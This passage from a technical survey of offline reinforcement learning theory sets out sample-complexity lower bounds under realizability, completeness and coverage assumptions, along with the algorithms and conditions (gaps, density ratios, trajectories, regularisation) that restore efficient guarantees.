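The proof describes a family of decision processes that share a function class and all satisfy the assumptions. Different members of the family call for different decisions but produce nearly the same data. Suppose that action 1 is best in half of the family, action 2 is best in the other half, and the wrong action costs L. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of the dataset, each averaged over the members of one half. Their total variation distance D_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ give to any event. One such event is that the learner picks action 1, so the probability of this choice can differ by at most D_TV between the halves. On a randomly chosen member, the expected loss is therefore at least

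(L/2) (1 − D_TV).

If D_TV is zero, the learner does no better than a coin toss. The distance grows with the number of samples n, and the proof shows that it stays small until n is very large. Averaging over each half matters because any two particular members may be easy to tell apart, but the learner does not know which two to compare.

Chen and Jiang used this kind of argument to show that some form of coverage is necessary. Their learner can choose its own data distribution, and its function class satisfies both realizability and completeness. It still needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon, because it must find the one action sequence in a tree that has a better reward. The logarithm of the class's size grows far more slowly, so the size of the class cannot explain the difficulty.

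### Linear values and well-spread features

In supervised learning, a linear predictor is easy to estimate if the data cover every feature direction. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that such coverage is not enough for decisions over many steps. The paper assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features and that the minimum eigenvalue of Σ_D is 1/d, the highest possible value for features of length at most 1. Evaluating a policy over H steps can still take on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

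With d = 8 and H = 10, the construction has ten levels, each with four ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the special state of the next level, and action 2 leads to the matching ordinary state of the next level. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. At each level, the eight ordinary state-action pairs have the eight coordinate vectors as features, with action 1 using the first four. The special state has the feature vector (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0). The data contain each ordinary pair equally often and never include the special states, so Σ_D is the identity matrix divided by 8. No policy has a relative condition number above 8.

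By linearity, the value of a special state is half the sum of four equal values, which is twice the value of taking action 1 in an ordinary state of the same level. Ordinary states give no reward before the last level, so the value of action 1 there equals the value of the next special state. Values therefore double with each level back from the last. At the last level, ordinary states give a reward of 1 or −1 with a mean of r₀, so the value of the first special state is 2¹⁰r₀ = 1,024r₀. This value is 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is 1/1,024. The only evidence about r₀ in the data is the average reward at the last level, and distinguishing a mean of 0 from a mean of 1/1,024 takes on the order of a million samples.

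Least-squares evaluation gives an unbiased estimate in this problem, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. The linear function class is not Bellman complete. If x is an estimate of the next special state's value and R is the current special state's reward, the Bellman update assigns x to action 1 in the ordinary states and R + x to the special state. A linear function that assigns x to action 1 in the ordinary states must assign 2x to the special state. These two values for the special state agree only if x equals R, the correct value.

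Choosing a good policy is just as hard as evaluating one. Wang and colleagues show this by adding an initial choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the problem above. A learner that cannot estimate the value of entering the problem cannot make this choice well.

In 2020, Philip Amortila, Nan Jiang and Tengyang Xie showed with only two states that even unlimited data may not be enough in the discounted setting. For example, suppose that state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, which gives an unknown reward r and leads back to itself. The values of the two states are γr/(1 − γ) and r/(1 − γ), which are linear in a single feature equal to γ in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If all the data come from state 1, they consist of one repeated tuple that does not depend on r. Yet at γ = 0.99 the minimum eigenvalue is 0.98 out of a possible 1, and the relative condition number for a process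 that starts in state 1 is 1.02.

Both problems would become easy if the data included the missing states, but *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that a better dataset does not always exist. The learner in that paper receives the best data distribution that anyone could choose without knowing which of a family of problems it faces, and it observes exact rewards and transition probabilities instead of samples. With linear values, it still needs exponentially more data than a learner that can interact with the environment.

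### Chen and Jiang's conjecture

None of these results applies when the concentrability coefficient is bounded. In Wang and colleagues' problem, for instance, every policy's coefficient is infinite because the process starts in a special state and never visits a state that appears in the data. The results therefore did not settle Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture that realizability is insufficient even when the data cover every policy.

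For a time the conjecture looked doubtful. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020), by Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang, presented an algorithm whose only assumption on the function class is realizability, though it requires a coverage condition stronger than concentrability. The paper also pointed out that the linear lower bounds use a weaker notion of coverage, which compares policy and data only through the functions in the class. Neither the algorithm nor the lower bounds therefore settled the conjecture, which assumes concentrability.

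Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved it. Their problem contains one real decision. In the starting state, action 1 leads to a state whose reward the learner knows. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states. Members of the subset are "planted" states, and the other intermediate states are "unplanted". A planted state leads either to X, which pays 1 at every later step, or to Y, which pays nothing. An unplanted state leads to Z or Y. No policy can reach the unplanted states or Z, but the data include all intermediate states equally often. There are two families of such problems:

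| | Half-planted family | Quarter-planted family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Expected later reward per step, from any intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of X, Y and Z among next states in the data | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

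Action 1 has value 3/8 on the same scale, so it is the right choice in the half-planted family and the wrong one in the quarter-planted family. The last row shows why simple counting cannot distinguish the families. Rewards do not help, because the data contain transitions into Z but no tuple that starts in Z and records its reward. The function class does not help either. It needs only two functions, one for each family, and each function gives all intermediate states the same value, so it does not show which ones are planted.

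The learner can make progress only if an intermediate state appears more than once. For example, a state that follows action 2 in one tuple is certain to be planted, and a second tuple may record where it leads. With many states, such repeats are rare. Foster and colleagues prove that D_TV is at most 1/2 when n ≤ (S − 5)^{1/3}/20, where S is the number of states. If the states were all possible 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white images, about 540 million tuples would not be enough. At γ = 0.99, the expected loss would still be at least 3% of the highest possible return on some member of the family. The concentrability coefficient is only 16 throughout. A learner that could interact with the environment would need to try action 2 only a few dozen times.

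Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable states, every intermediate state in them would be planted, and the learner could identify the family from the frequency of X. Adding data from unreachable states is harmful because the learner cannot tell that those data are irrelevant.

Completeness would require a far larger function class. Applying the Bellman operator of a quarter-planted problem to the half-planted value function gives γ/2 at planted states and γ/6 at unplanted ones, in units of 1/(1 − γ). Because these values differ, a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of planted states, and the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to the number of states.

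The construction works even for a linear class with d = 2, using the two functions as features, and a version of it has only three steps. The transitions must be random, because realizability and concentrability are sufficient when transitions are deterministic.

Real datasets do not contain unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues give a second construction in which policies generate all the data. It places several layers of planted and unplanted states before Z, which makes Z reachable but only with a probability that halves with each layer. The data can then leave out Z almost entirely while the coefficient C stays moderate. The number of samples needed is of order

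min{ S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32}, 2^{1/(1−γ)} }.

At C = 640 and γ = 0.95, both exponential terms are about a million.

### Complete trajectories and merged states

The data in the second construction still come from particular time steps and omit what happens later in an episode. Real logs usually contain whole trajectories, and Foster and colleagues left open whether these would help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that whole trajectories do not help in the worst case, at least for evaluating a fixed policy.

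Their analysis starts from the fact that, in a large state space, the learner rarely sees a state twice. If every function in F gives two states the same values, the learner has no basis for treating them differently and can only merge them. Merging all such states into groups produces a smaller process. For a deterministic policy π, the probability of moving from group G to group G′ is an average over the data,

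P̄(G′ | G) = Σ_{s∈G} d^D(s, π(s)) P(G′ | s, π(s)) / Σ_{s∈G} d^D(s, π(s)).

The aggregated concentrability coefficient C̄ is the largest ratio of the policy's occupancy in the merged process to the data probability, taken over collections of groups with probability at least ε in the merged process. Jia and colleagues prove that evaluating the policy to within ε can require on the order of C̄/ε samples, up to logarithms. For the groupings induced by pairs of functions in F, an algorithm succeeds with about C̄H⁶ log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ samples. The bounds depend differently on ε, but both contain C̄ in place of the ordinary concentrability coefficient.

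This explains the first construction of Foster and colleagues. Merging the intermediate states gives a process in which action 2 leads to Z with probability 3/8. The data contain no tuples from Z, so C̄ is infinite, although no policy reaches Z in the real process. Merging can also improve coverage. If all states at each step are in one group, C̄ is 1 regardless of the density ratios.

Jia and colleagues then construct a problem in which a single behaviour policy generates the data at every step, and the ordinary coefficient is of order H³ but C̄ is exponential in H. It has three kinds of state, each standing for many observed states. Under the policy of interest, kind 1 leads to kind 2, kind 2 to kind 3, and kind 3 to itself, so by the third step the policy is always in kind 3. The function class gives kinds 1 and 2 the same values. Most of the data for this merged group come from kind 1,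 which leads to kind 2, so in the merged process the policy seems to stay in the group for a long time. With a horizon of 60, the policy in the merged process has a probability of at least 11% of being in the group at step 30, but only about one in a billion data points from that step lies there.

Complete trajectories would reveal more in this problem because the learner could see where a state leads after two steps. Jia and colleagues remove this advantage by repeating each step K times. During the repetitions, one action keeps the current state and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The behaviour policy chooses between them at random, so with K = 21 only about one trajectory in a million preserves the connection between one original step and the next. The policy of interest always keeps the state, so its value does not change, and the concentrability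 coefficient at most doubles. Evaluating this policy then requires a number of trajectories exponential in H, even with only two actions and two functions in F.

### Coverage of the optimal policy with completeness

The constructions of Wang, Foster, Jia and their colleagues all violate Bellman completeness. With completeness, realizability of Q⋆ is enough if the data cover every policy. If the data cover only the comparator, the version-space guarantee of Xie, Cheng and colleagues requires F to contain Q^π for every policy considered. Practical methods such as conservative Q-learning, which penalises high values for actions that are rare in the data, approximate only Q⋆. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved that the combination of Q⋆ realizability, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy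 is not sufficient.

In their problem, each episode begins with a choice between actions u and v. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in a group W_A. The other gives a reward of 1 with the higher probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in a group W_B. Each group has m states, and the learner does not know which states belong to which group. Every state in W_A leads to a state s_A, and every state in W_B leads to a state s_B.

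At the last step, the agent chooses among x, y and z. Action z gives a reward of 0 at s_A and 1 at s_B. One of x and y gives −2 in both states, and the other gives 1 at s_A and 0 at s_B. The optimal policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then z, for an expected return of 3/2 + Δ. The behaviour policy chooses u and v equally often and always finishes with z, so the optimal policy's concentrability coefficient is 2. The data contain separate tuples, not whole episodes.

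F needs only four functions, because only two things about Q⋆ are unknown: whether u or v gives slightly more reward, and whether x or y is the trap. Under optimal play, s_A and s_B both have value 1, so every state in W_A and W_B also has value 1. The Bellman update of any function in F is therefore also in F.

Since the data never include x or y, the learner cannot identify the trap. Picking x or y at random would give an average reward of −1/2 at s_A, so z is the best choice in both places. The learner then has to reach s_B, so it must know whether u or v leads to W_B. It could find out by comparing the rewards for u and v, but detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. It could also learn this from a state that follows u or v in one tuple and reappears in another tuple that shows where the state leads, but such a repeat becomes likely only after about √m samples.

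With n tuples from each of the three stages and m ≥ 4n², Liu and colleagues bound the expected loss from below by

½ (1 + Δ) (1 − 6n²/m − 4√n Δ).

Suppose each group contains a trillion states, Δ is 0.00001 and n is 100,000. The subtracted terms are 0.06 and 0.013, so the loss is at least 0.46. A learner that ignored all 300,000 tuples, chose between u and v by coin toss and finished with z would lose 0.50.

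In this example the learner knows Q⋆ almost perfectly for every action in the data. Both u and v are worth 1.5 to within 0.00001, and a learner that could identify the trap would lose at most that much by choosing either. But Q⋆ assumes optimal choices later, and the learner cannot tell from the data how to make them at s_A. If it chooses the safe action z there, the route through W_A is worth 0.5 instead of 1.5. A learner that fails to distinguish two actions whose values differ by Δ normally loses only Δ, but here it can lose about 1.

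The version-space guarantee avoids this problem because it assumes more. The policy that always finishes with z has value 0 in W_A and 1 in W_B, so a class containing its Q-function for every possible grouping would be enormous. Covering all policies would also solve the problem, since a single observation of x or y would reveal the trap.

To make the bound depend on the target error ε, Liu and colleagues add an earlier state from which only a fraction 4ε of episodes enter the problem. The rest end with no reward. At ε = 0.01, 96% of the data are uninformative. The number of samples needed becomes of order

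(1/ε) min{ √S, 1/Δ² }.

A version for complete trajectories inserts extra steps that mix the two groups, much as Jia and colleagues do.

The obstacle also affects suboptimal comparators. Suppose u gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and v does so with probability 0.5, whichever group they lead to, and the comparator goes through s_B and finishes with z. The learner can quickly find out that u has the higher expected reward, but can no longer infer from this which action leads to W_B. Competing with the comparator then requires a number of samples that grows with m, even though the best first action is better by 0.1. Pessimistic methods that rely on Q^π or on a model of the transitions can compete with any comparator the data cover, but realizability of Q⋆ does not support the same guarantee.

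| Source | Coverage | Function class | Data | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Minimum eigenvalue 1/d | Linear; contains Q^π for every policy | Separate tuples | (d/2)^H |
| Foster and colleagues, first result | C ≤ 16 for all policies | Two functions; contains Q^π for every policy | Tuples, some from unreachable states | S^{1/3} |
| Foster and colleagues, second result | C ≥ 64 for all policies | Two functions; contains Q^π for every policy | Tuples that policies generate | min{S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32}, 2^{1/(1−γ)}} |
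| Jia and colleagues | C of order H³ | Two functions; contains Q^π for the evaluated policy | Complete trajectories | Exponential in H, for evaluation |
| Liu and colleagues | C = 2 for the optimal policy | Four functions; contains Q⋆; complete | Separate tuples | (1/ε) min{√S, 1/Δ²} |

### Hard problems and typical ones

Each of these bounds concerns the worst case in a family of problems, so an algorithm may still do well on many problems in that family. For example, a learner that always chooses action 1 loses nothing on any half-planted problem. Jia and colleagues make the same point about trajectories, noting that "not all MDPs are the worst-case," and leave open how much complete trajectories help on more ordinary problems.

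The constructions with hidden groups also depend on the states in a group sharing no recognisable features. Any subset of the right size could be the planted one, so the learner cannot use what it learns about one state to predict another. In many applications, however, similar patients or similar images behave similarly. If planted states looked different from unplanted ones, a modest number of tuples would be enough to train a classifier to separate them, and the learner could then estimate how often planted states lead to X. Assuming such a difference would amount to assuming a small class of transition models, which is one of the assumptions that restore the guarantees.

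The constructions also depend on carefully chosen numbers. Foster and colleagues set the reward in Z so that planted and unplanted states have equal values. If the values differed, the functions in F could help separate the two groups. In Liu and colleagues' problem, the difficulty for the optimal policy largely disappears when the gap is large. At Δ = 0.1, for example, the 1/Δ² term is only 100. Small gaps are not unusual, however. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the best action has neighbours with almost the same value, and the smallest gap is typically zero.

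## Assumptions that restore the guarantees

The hard problems constructed by Foster, Jia, Liu and their colleagues rely on hidden groups of states, on next states about which the data contain no further information, or on actions with almost equal values. An extra assumption can rule out one of these features. Theorists have strengthened the coverage condition, added a class of density ratios, used complete trajectories, or required the best action's value to exceed the others by a margin. In each case, the amount of data needed becomes polynomial in the horizon, the coverage coefficient and 1/ε, but the exponents differ widely.

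### Stronger coverage

The algorithm of *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* works with any function class that contains Q⋆. In return it needs pushforward concentrability, which is Munos's 2003 condition with a requirement on actions added:

P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_S d^D(s′), d₀(s′) ≤ C_S d^D(s′) and π_D(a | s) ≥ 1/C_A

for every state, action and next state. The product C = C_S C_A then bounds the density ratio of every policy, so the condition implies all-policy coverage. The first construction of Foster and colleagues violates it. Unplanted states lead to Z, but no tuple starts in Z, so C_S is infinite.

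The algorithm builds on piecewise-constant classes. Suppose we divide the state-action pairs into groups and let the class contain every function that is constant within each group. Least-squares regression then averages the targets within each group. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two functions, so a Bellman update followed by regression still multiplies that difference by at most γ. Repeated rounds converge to a single function, which is Q⋆ if Q⋆ is constant within each group. On Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, for example, the iteration no longer diverges if each state forms its own group.

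Few useful classes are piecewise constant, so the algorithm builds the groups from two candidate functions at a time, f and f′. It rounds their values to a grid and groups together state-action pairs that have the same rounded values under both functions. With a grid of 20 values, two functions produce at most 400 groups. Using many functions at once would create too many groups, since ten functions could produce 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

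To compare f with f′, the algorithm regresses the targets r + γ max_{a′} f(s′, a′) onto the groups and measures how far the result is from f on the data. If f = Q⋆, this distance is close to zero for every f′, because groups built from Q⋆ can represent Q⋆. If f is far from Q⋆, the distance is large when f′ = Q⋆. The algorithm scores each f by its largest distance over all f′ and returns the function with the lowest score. Comparisons between two wrong functions are unreliable, but they can only raise the score of a wrong function.

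For a suboptimality of at most εV_max, the number of tuples needed is of order

C² log(|F|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁸ ε⁴),

up to logarithms. Half of the exponent on ε is the usual statistical rate. The other half comes from the number of groups, because higher accuracy needs a finer grid.

The proof needs the stronger coverage condition because errors accumulate in the merged process that Jia and colleagues analyse, in which all the pairs in a group share the same average transitions. This process can visit states that no real policy reaches, so ordinary density ratios do not limit the errors there. Pushforward concentrability carries over to the merged process because each merged transition probability is an average of real ones, and every real one is at most C_S d^D(s′). The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The paper describes a simple on-policy case where the algorithm works even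 though the condition is violated, and a contrived dataset where the algorithm fails despite ordinary all-policy coverage.

The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, since a class of a million functions needs about 10¹² comparisons. It is better suited to choosing among a few Q-functions produced by other algorithms, where it only assumes that one candidate is close to Q⋆. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it this way. Jiang and Xie give a version for evaluating a fixed policy, with Q^π in place of Q⋆.

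### Modelling the density ratio

Completeness was needed to estimate the squared Bellman error, but the telescoping equality contains only its plain average under the policy. With w^π = d^π/d^D, this average is

E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] = E_{d^D}[ w^π(s, a) ( f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π) ) ].

The right-hand side is an average over the data. Nothing in it is squared, so the randomness of s′ averages out, and the learner doesn't need a second sample of the next state or a second regression.

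Since w^π is unknown, the learner takes a class W of candidate weight functions and looks for an f in F whose weighted average Bellman error is close to zero for every w in W. Q^π passes this test because its Bellman error is zero at every state-action pair. If W contains w^π, any function that passes gives nearly the right return. To evaluate a fixed policy, it is therefore enough that F contains Q^π and W contains w^π.

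This is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In their problem, the weight of an intermediate state depends on whether that state is planted, so W would need a separate function for every possible set of planted states, and log|W| would grow in proportion to the number of states.

To learn a policy this way without assumptions about every candidate, we would like to assume only that F contains Q⋆ and W contains w⋆, the density ratio of an optimal policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show that these assumptions can be insufficient when actions tie. In state A, action L leads to state B, which gives reward 1. Action R leads to state C, where one of two actions gives reward 1 and the other gives 0. Both actions at A therefore have value 1. The data include both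 actions at A and the reward at B, but nothing from C. If W also contains a false weight function that puts its weight on R and then on B, the learner cannot distinguish it from w⋆, even with unlimited data. A learner that chooses R and guesses at C loses 1/2 on average.

Zhan and colleagues break such ties with a penalty on the weights. Their algorithm solves

max over w ∈ W, min over v ∈ V of (1 − γ) E_{d₀}[v(s)] + E_{d^D}[ w(s, a)( r + γv(s′) − v(s) ) ] − (α/2) E_{d^D}[ w(s, a)² ],

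shown here with a quadratic penalty. Without the last term, this is the linear program for the optimal policy. The product w·d^D stands for an occupancy, and v makes the probability of being in each state match the probability of arriving there. When α is zero, the optimal v is the optimal state-value function. The penalty makes the objective curved in w, so the solution w_α is unique and any w that does almost as well must be close to it. In the example, the solution v_α is higher at B than at C, so a realizable V has to contain a function that separates these states.

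The penalty also causes the slow rate. Sampling changes the objective by order 1/√n. Because the curvature is α, the resulting error in w, and so in the policy, is of order (1/(α²n))^{1/4}. Coming within ε of the regularised optimal policy therefore takes on the order of 1/(α²ε⁴) tuples. Coming within ε of the true optimal policy also requires α to shrink in proportion to ε, which raises the number of tuples to order 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

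The assumptions concern v_α and w_α rather than the usual value function and density ratio. Because v_α satisfies no Bellman equation, it is hard to judge whether a function class contains it. The method is still useful when the data cover no optimal policy, because the user can add the constraint w ≤ B, and the learner then competes with the best policy whose density ratio is at most B. The learned policy chooses actions in proportion to ŵ(s, a)π_D(a | s), so the learner must know or estimate the behaviour policy.

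Chen and Jiang, who made the 2019 conjecture, took another approach to ties in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022). They assume that in every state the best action is better than any other by at least a gap Δ. Their setting has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The learner discards every function in F that has a smaller gap or fails the weighted test. From the rest, it picks the function f̂ with the lowest predicted return J_f̂ and acts greedily with respect to it.

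Let η be a bound on the average Bellman error of f̂ under π⋆ at each step. If we follow π⋆ through an episode, f̂ rates the chosen action at least Δ below its own favourite whenever the two policies disagree. Adding this up gives

J(π⋆) ≥ J_f̂ ≥ J(π⋆) − Hη + Δ · E_{π⋆}[number of disagreements].

The first inequality holds because Q⋆ also passes the tests and f̂ has the lowest prediction. The expected number of disagreements is therefore at most Hη/Δ. The policies behave identically until they first disagree, and the loss after that is at most H, so the suboptimality is at most H²η/Δ. In total, about

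C²H⁷ log(|F||W|H/δ) / (ε²Δ²)

tuples suffice, where C bounds the weights in W.

Even without a gap, J_f̂ is within Hη of the optimal return. The learner can therefore estimate that return from about C²H⁵ log(|F||W|H/δ)/ε² tuples, although it may not find a policy that achieves it. With H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, finding the policy takes 10,000 times as much data as estimating the return. The estimate is useful for checking whether a policy from another source is close to optimal, if someone can evaluate that policy.

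The algorithm requires Δ as an input. If Δ is unknown, Chen and Jiang try values of H, H/2, H/4 and so on, and test each resulting policy in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. They also relax the assumption to let the gap vanish in a few states if no function in W gives those states much weight.

### Complete trajectories

The lower bound of Foster and colleagues holds for separate tuples even if every policy's Q-function is linear in two features. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) prove that complete trajectories make efficient learning possible if the Q-functions of all policies are linear in d known features and the data come from a single behaviour policy with all-policy coverage at every step. About C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The negative result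 of Jia and colleagues for trajectories does not apply here, because the function class in that result contains the Q-function of only the evaluated policy.

The proof depends on the range of a state, which is the most that the choice of action there can change the return under any later policy. Gellért Weisz and colleagues found in 2023 that if no state has a low range, the process behaves as if its rewards and transitions were linear in the features. The Bellman update of any function is then linear too. Low-range states break this linearity, but the choice of action matters little there, so the learner can skip them by letting the behaviour policy act and adding up the rewards until the next state without a low range. A complete trajectory contains both this sum and that next state, whereas a separate tuple covers only one step.

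The learner does not know in advance which states have a low range, so the algorithm of Tkachuk and colleagues searches over all possible answers. They left open whether an efficient algorithm exists. Their bound on the number of trajectories is also large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 100 billion for C = 2, H = 10, d = 5 and an allowed error of 1 out of a maximum return of 10.

An efficient algorithm has since followed. Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, assumes that

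Q_h^π(s, a) = φ_h(s, a)ᵀθ_h^π with ‖θ_h^π‖ ≤ B, and d_h^π(s, a) ≤ C d_h^D(s, a),

for every step h, every state-action pair and every deterministic policy π that depends only on the current state and step. The learner knows B and C but not the behaviour policy.

The algorithm works backwards and solves one convex regression per step. The regression target is the sum of rewards along the logged trajectory, up to the first later state where the fitted values of the best and worst actions differ by at least 2W. W is the uncertainty of the fit. The algorithm replaces the rewards from that state onwards with the highest fitted value minus W. For example, if two actions have fitted values 5 and 3, and W = 0.8, the replacement is 4.2. The true value of the first action is at least 4.2 and that of the second is at most 3.8, so some random mixture of the two actions is worth exactly 4.2.

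The regression targets are therefore, on average, the Q-values of a policy that uses this mixture at the states where the sum stops and follows the behaviour policy elsewhere. That policy's Q-function is linear by assumption, so a linear function can match the expected targets in each regression. Bellman completeness would also ensure this, but it is not required here. The learner never has to compute the mixture.

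The number of trajectories required grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and polynomially in H, d, C and log B. The computing time is also polynomial. A lower bound with two actions shows that no algorithm can improve the exponent on ε.

Zheng also gives a version that replaces the density-ratio condition with a relative condition number of at most C for every policy. This version needs about CH³d(B² + H²d)/ε² trajectories, which is 6 million in the example above with B = 10, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The hard problem of Wang and colleagues also has small relative condition numbers, but no behaviour policy could have produced its data from the normal starting state.

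### Separating decisions from estimation

In Liu and colleagues' lower bound, the learner can narrow down Q⋆ and still not know how to act. They split the suboptimality into two parts to explain what is missing.

Let F_conf be the set of functions that the data have not ruled out, and assume that it contains Q⋆. Consider every process M whose optimal Q-function belongs to F_conf. Let π_M be the optimal policy of M, J_M the return in M, and D_M(f) the square of f's average Bellman error in M under π_M. The learner chooses π, possibly at random, to minimise

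max over M of E[ J_M(π_M) − J_M(π) ] − λ max_{f ∈ F_conf} D_M(f),

where λ is a positive number. The minimum is the decision complexity. Since the true process M⋆ is one of the candidates,

E[ J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ] ≤ decision complexity + λ max_{f ∈ F_conf} D_{M⋆}(f).

The maximum in the last term is the estimation error, which is small if the data cover π⋆ and rule out functions with large errors.

This rule is pessimistic about regret instead of return. Suppose there are two actions, and the data allow their values to be either (1, 0) or (0.49, 0.51). Picking the function with the lowest predicted return, as the gap-based algorithm does without its screening step, selects the second pair and therefore the second action. That action loses 1 if the first pair is correct, while the first action loses at most 0.02 in either case.

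Three conditions keep the decision complexity small:

- **A value gap.** If Q⋆ has a gap Δ, the decision complexity is at most H²/(2λΔ²) plus λ times the estimation error. The algorithm does not need to know Δ. Setting λ proportional to √n makes the suboptimality fall as 1/√n when the estimation error falls as 1/n, although the bound then grows as 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ.
- **A curved decision boundary.** With continuous actions, which usually leave no gap, it is enough that an action whose features are a distance x from those of the best action loses at least κx^β, if Q⋆ is linear and every policy's Q-values change smoothly with the features. Near-ties are then harmless, because they occur only between actions with similar consequences. For β = 2 and an estimation error of order 1/n, the required data grow as 1/ε⁴.
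- **A regularised objective.** If the return includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as a KL divergence, the best policy is unique and changes smoothly with the Q-function. The required data grow as 1/ε². Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues had obtained 1/ε⁴ in 2023, but they measured the loss in unregularised return.

The estimation error is also small under other conditions. With Bellman completeness, it is proportional to C/n, where C is the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy. If W contains the optimal policy's density ratio, the error is proportional to B_W²/n, where B_W is the largest weight in W.

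The remaining condition is low Bellman rank, which means that the average Bellman error of any f under any policy π is an inner product ⟨X(π), Y(f)⟩ of two vectors with few entries. Here the data must come in pairs of independent tuples from the same randomly drawn policy. Multiplying the two errors in a pair gives an unbiased estimate of the squared average error for that policy, much as Baird's two next states did for a single state-action pair. Coverage is measured by

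X(π⋆)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X(π⋆), with Σ the average of X(π)X(π)ᵀ over the policies that produced the data.

This is the analogue of mean-feature coverage, with one vector per policy. The estimation error falls only as 1/√n, so with a gap or a regularised objective, the required data grow as 1/ε⁴. Liu and colleagues adapt the construction of Jia and colleagues to prove that learning can again require exponentially many samples if single tuples replace the pairs or if the usual density ratio replaces this coverage measure.

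Any condition on decisions works with any condition on estimation, giving nine combinations. Chen and Jiang had already studied a gap combined with density ratios, and Uehara and colleagues had studied a regularised objective combined with density ratios. The other seven combinations are new. Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra showed in 2024 that linear classes don't need a condition on decisions, since Q⋆ realizability, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are enough.

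One of the new combinations, completeness with a regularised objective, matches the setting of conservative Q-learning. Earlier analyses of this method covered only finite problems without function approximation. Liu and colleagues study a version that minimises

E_D[ f(s) − f(s, a) ] + τ E_D[ ( f(s, a) − (T̂f)(s, a) )² ],

where E_D averages over the dataset, f(s) is the best regularised value in state s according to f, and T̂f is the result of a separate regression onto a class G that contains the Bellman update of every f in F. The second term keeps the Bellman error small on the data. Given that, f(s, a) is close to r + f(s′) on average, so the first term is close to the average of f(s) − f(s′) − r. If a policy generated the data, these differences cancel from one step to the next and leave the predicted value at the start minus the average return in the data. Minimising the first term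 therefore lowers the predicted return, as an explicitly pessimistic algorithm would.

With a KL penalty of weight α, the suboptimality in regularised return is at most of order

(H⁴/α²) ( τH² log(|F||G|/δ)/n + HC/τ ).

Setting τ proportional to √n makes the bound fall as 1/√n. Halving α, which weakens the penalty, multiplies the required data by sixteen.

The table lists the known results for each set of assumptions. "Impossible" means that no algorithm succeeds on every problem that satisfies the assumptions with a polynomial amount of data. The rates show only the dependence on ε and the gap.

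| Coverage | Function class and other conditions | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | Q⋆; complete | Tuples | 1/ε² (Chen and Jiang, 2019) |
| All policies | Q^π for every policy | Tuples | Impossible (Foster and colleagues) |
| Pushforward | Q⋆ | Tuples | 1/ε⁴ (*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*) |
| All policies | Q^π for the evaluated policy | Trajectories | Impossible, even for evaluation (Jia and colleagues) |
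| All policies | Linear Q^π for every policy | Trajectories | 1/ε² (Tkachuk and colleagues); efficiently computable (Zheng) |
| Comparator | Q^π for every policy; completeness for the comparator | Tuples | 1/ε² (Xie and colleagues) |
| Optimal policy | Q⋆; complete | Tuples or trajectories | Impossible (Liu and colleagues) |
| Optimal policy | Q⋆; complete; linear | Tuples | Possible (Golowich and Moitra) |
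| Optimal policy | Q⋆; complete; gap or regularised objective | Tuples | 1/ε² (Liu and colleagues) |
| Optimal policy | Q⋆ and w⋆; known gap Δ | Tuples | 1/(ε²Δ²) (Chen and Jiang, 2022) |
| Optimal policy | Regularised v_α and w_α | Tuples | 1/ε⁶ (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Optimal policy's vector X(π⋆) | Q⋆; low Bellman rank; gap or regularised objective | Pairs of tuples from the same policy | 1/ε⁴ (Liu and colleagues) |

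## Learning a reward model from preferences

The guarantees so far assume that the data include a reward for every logged action. Preference data record only which of two responses an annotator preferred, so the learner must also estimate the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences depend only on differences in reward, so coverage depends on which pairs of responses the data contain.

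### Coverage of feature differences

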